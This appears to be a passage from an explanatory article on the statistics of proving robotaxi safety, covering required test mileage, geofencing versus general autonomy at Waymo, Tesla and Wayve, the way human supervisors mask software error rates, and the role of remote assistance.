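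### When the record isn't perfect

Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than people. If h is the human rate and r is the fleet's true rate, then

miles needed = r × (1.645 / (h − r))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95 per cent confidence level. A fleet with 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of passing the test, and 11 billion to have an 80 per cent chance. Smaller improvements take more miles to prove. With 5 per cent fewer deaths, an 80 per cent chance would take 215 billion miles.

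The formula is unreliable for large improvements. It implies that a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths would need only 78 million miles, over which it would average a sixth of a death. But even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) explains that the formula relies on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated differently, or the 5 billion figure, because a fleet would average about 43 deaths over that distance.

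For small counts, the Poisson distribution gives the required distances directly.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. If these are counted regardless of fault, the company would need more than twice the miles it had driven by June 2026 to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even with no further deaths. Its injury record is much more conclusive. Based on the 183 injury crashes in its last safety update, its rate of such crashes is about 79 to 85 per cent lower than that of human drivers, if chance is the only source of error.

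### Why a record may not carry to the next city

The upper bound applies only to the mix of roads and weather in which the fleet has driven. Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles in a dry city without an injury crash, and only 100,000 of those miles were in heavy rain. Overall, the record rules out any rate above 0.03 injury crashes per million miles, which is far below the human average. In heavy rain, it rules out only rates above 30 per million, about eight times the human average.

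Suppose the company moves to a city where a tenth of driving is in heavy rain. Its injury crash rate there could be as high as 0.1 × 30, or 3 per million miles, which is close to the human average and a hundred times the first city's bound. The car may be excellent in rain, but the 100 million miles aren't enough to show it.

Kalra and Paddock say in a footnote that their required test distances apply to a car that can drive anywhere, and that a system with a limited domain needs a human benchmark for that domain. Comparing a robotaxi on Phoenix's wide streets with the national average could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo avoids this by using county benchmarks, which are easier to build for a geofenced fleet than for one scattered across the country.

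Safety evidence from one city partly carries over to another. Pedestrians, cars and traffic lights are much the same, and Waymo's large reductions in injury crashes have appeared in several cities. But an unfamiliar hazard can still appear after a long good record. The Austin school district was still catching Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses after the company had driven more than 100 million miles.

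Software changes also weaken the evidence, because older miles were driven by earlier versions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, focused tests and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in. A geofenced taxi service is in effect a pilot study that expands over time, and it limits how many people a hidden fault can affect while the company finds out whether one exists.

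### The case for driving anywhere

Supporters of general autonomy think geofencing gives up too much. A system that can handle any road collects data from every kind of place, including unusual junctions and bad weather that a single city lacks. It can also serve small towns and country roads that no company would pay to survey. If it already copes with varied conditions, it should encounter fewer unfamiliar situations in a new city.

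Elluswamy made this argument for Tesla in July, saying that launching in a new city took relatively little effort, that the time needed would "trend towards zero", and that Tesla would eventually open whole states at once. In April, he said Tesla's supervised system in the Netherlands had the same design and training procedure as the American one, but with more European data. So the method carried over, though the car still needed examples from the new region.

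Wayve, a British company, offers a test from outside Tesla. It trains a single system end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, and doesn't depend on HD maps. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reports that Wayve has tested in more than 500 cities across 70 countries. No geofenced company has driven in nearly as many places, so the tests are good evidence that a car can drive, in some fashion, on roads nobody has prepared for it.

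The drives in these 500 cities are poor evidence that the system could drive there alone. A safety driver was on hand to take over, and even at 1,000 miles per city the cars would have covered only 500,000 miles in total. If they had injured no one over that distance, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 6 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers in Waymo's cities have a lower rate than that.

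Wayve's first taxi service fits the same pattern. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed its cars for supervised trips (Ingham, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, 2026), and rides began through Uber's app on 3 September. Wayve (2026) says that passengers in its Ford Mustang Mach-Es can travel anywhere in London except to airports. The service therefore covered roughly 600 square miles on its first day, more than Waymo serves in any single metropolitan area. But Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. Wayve could open nearly all of London at once because it kept a human driver ready to take over, as Tesla did in its customers' cars.

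### What a supervisor hides

A supervised car's crash record measures the software and the human together:

observed crash rate = rate of software errors that would cause a crash × share the supervisor fails to catch

Suppose the software makes such an error once every 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99 per cent of these errors. The car will crash once per million miles, which looks better than a human driver, but without the supervisor it would crash a hundred times as often. A second car whose software made an error once every 100,000 miles, with an inattentive supervisor who caught only 90 per cent, would have the same crash rate. Nobody could tell from the crash rates alone which car was ready to drive without a supervisor.

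Tesla tries to estimate the missing number by examining takeovers. Elluswamy said in April that employees drive a large test fleet across the United States, and that Tesla simulates what would have happened after each intervention. Google was already doing something similar with its test drivers in 2015. The method depends on the simulator correctly predicting whether other road users would have braked, swerved or done nothing. It also depends on what counts as an intervention, since a supervisor who takes over too early makes the software look worse than it is.

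Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driverless miles, because human supervisors may unconsciously handle situations that the software would otherwise have to face. The argument suits Waymo, which has far more driverless miles than anyone else in America, but Tesla's behaviour supports it. After billions of supervised miles, Tesla still put monitors in its first taxis, then had chase cars follow the taxis that ran without them.

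Supervised miles are much better for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles should turn up about 100 times in Tesla's first 10 billion supervised miles, but only two or three times in Waymo's 271 million miles. Tesla can train on those cases if it recognises them in the data. This advantage should shorten the time a company needs in each new city, though it can't replace driverless miles.

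### How the two designs have converged

The companies' software now differs less than their arguments do. In October 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. It took in camera images, with no lidar or radar, and produced a planned path, the positions of nearby objects and the layout of the road, all as text, including the coordinates. EMMA matched or beat leading methods at planning on nuScenes. The researchers also reported that it could consider only a few images at a time, lacked accurate three-dimensional sensing and needed a great deal of computing.

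EMMA was an experiment, and Waymo's taxis kept their lidar. But Waymo has since moved its fleet in a similar direction, towards a few large models trained on data. Waymo says that separate modules for each task, which it calls "modular spaghetti", became impossible to maintain as the system grew, and that large models let data rather than brittle human assumptions determine what matters. According to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), one foundation model underlies the driver, the simulator and a "critic" that looks for bad driving.

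Waymo's and Tesla's software still differs in two ways. Waymo uses its Gemini-trained model only for unusual scenes, because such models are too slow to control the car in real time and lack spatial precision. It also considers its separate check on each trajectory essential, because it is hard to see how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Tesla describes its own design as "pixels in, controls out".

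Tesla has moved somewhat closer to Waymo in how it prepares new areas. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Robotaxi service area in Austin* reported that the company was mapping parts of the city before expanding its zone there. This is weak evidence, because Tesla Oracle is an enthusiasts' site and the article did not establish what the map recorded or whether the taxis used it. The article also gave fine-tuning the Cybertruck's software as a purpose of the mapping, and the cars could have been collecting training examples.

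Musk's plan to confirm each area before releasing unsupervised driving there is better evidence, because someone at Tesla must learn which junctions are difficult. Waymo stores much of that local knowledge in a map that people can inspect. Tesla may store it in the trained network, in a list of approved streets, or in both. In any of these cases, Tesla is preparing roads one area at a time, which falls short of general autonomy as this debate usually defines it.

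### Help from a distance

Both companies also depend on remote staff, who step in when the software fails. If lidar and HD maps are crutches because they make up for weak software, the word fits these staff better.

Waymo's cars in California needed remote advice about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026. If each request took a minute, the total would be under 30 hours of work a day for more than 2,000 cars, which is a small amount. But requests can arrive together, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights failed. Then the cars wait in the road, and having so few assistants is no longer a benefit.

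Remote driving demands more of the person and of the connection. If the video and steering commands are delayed by a total of half a second, a car at 30 miles an hour travels almost 7 metres before it responds. At 2 miles an hour it travels 45 centimetres, which is manageable on an open street but not beside a tree stump. In a camera-only car, the remote driver sees through the same cameras as the software, so handing over to a human doesn't restore the view if glare or dirt has blinded the cameras.

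Crash reports can also obscure a remote driver's role. Motorhead found that in all five crashes with a remote driver, Tesla told NHTSA that its automated system was "verified engaged". It would be wrong to count those crashes as software failures or those miles as software miles. Without the total number of takeovers, it is also impossible to tell whether remote driving is a rare remedy or a routine part of the service.

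How many cars each remote worker watches matters just as much. In March, Electrek (2026) described Tesla's four to eight unsupervised cars in Austin as "remotely supervised" and called them a technology demonstration. If each worker watched one car all day, they would be doing a safety monitor's job remotely, and the fleet would save nothing on labour. The business would be workable if one person answered occasional calls from 50 cars. Tesla's later growth to more than a thousand vehicles makes constant one-to-one supervision less likely, but the company has not disclosed the ratio.

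Relying on remote help also limits where a driverless car can go. Musk says a Tesla needs no mobile or Wi-Fi connection to drive safely, which may well be true, but it needs one to call for help when it won't move. The country roads that no company will pay to map often have the weakest signal, and they are far from anyone who could collect the car.
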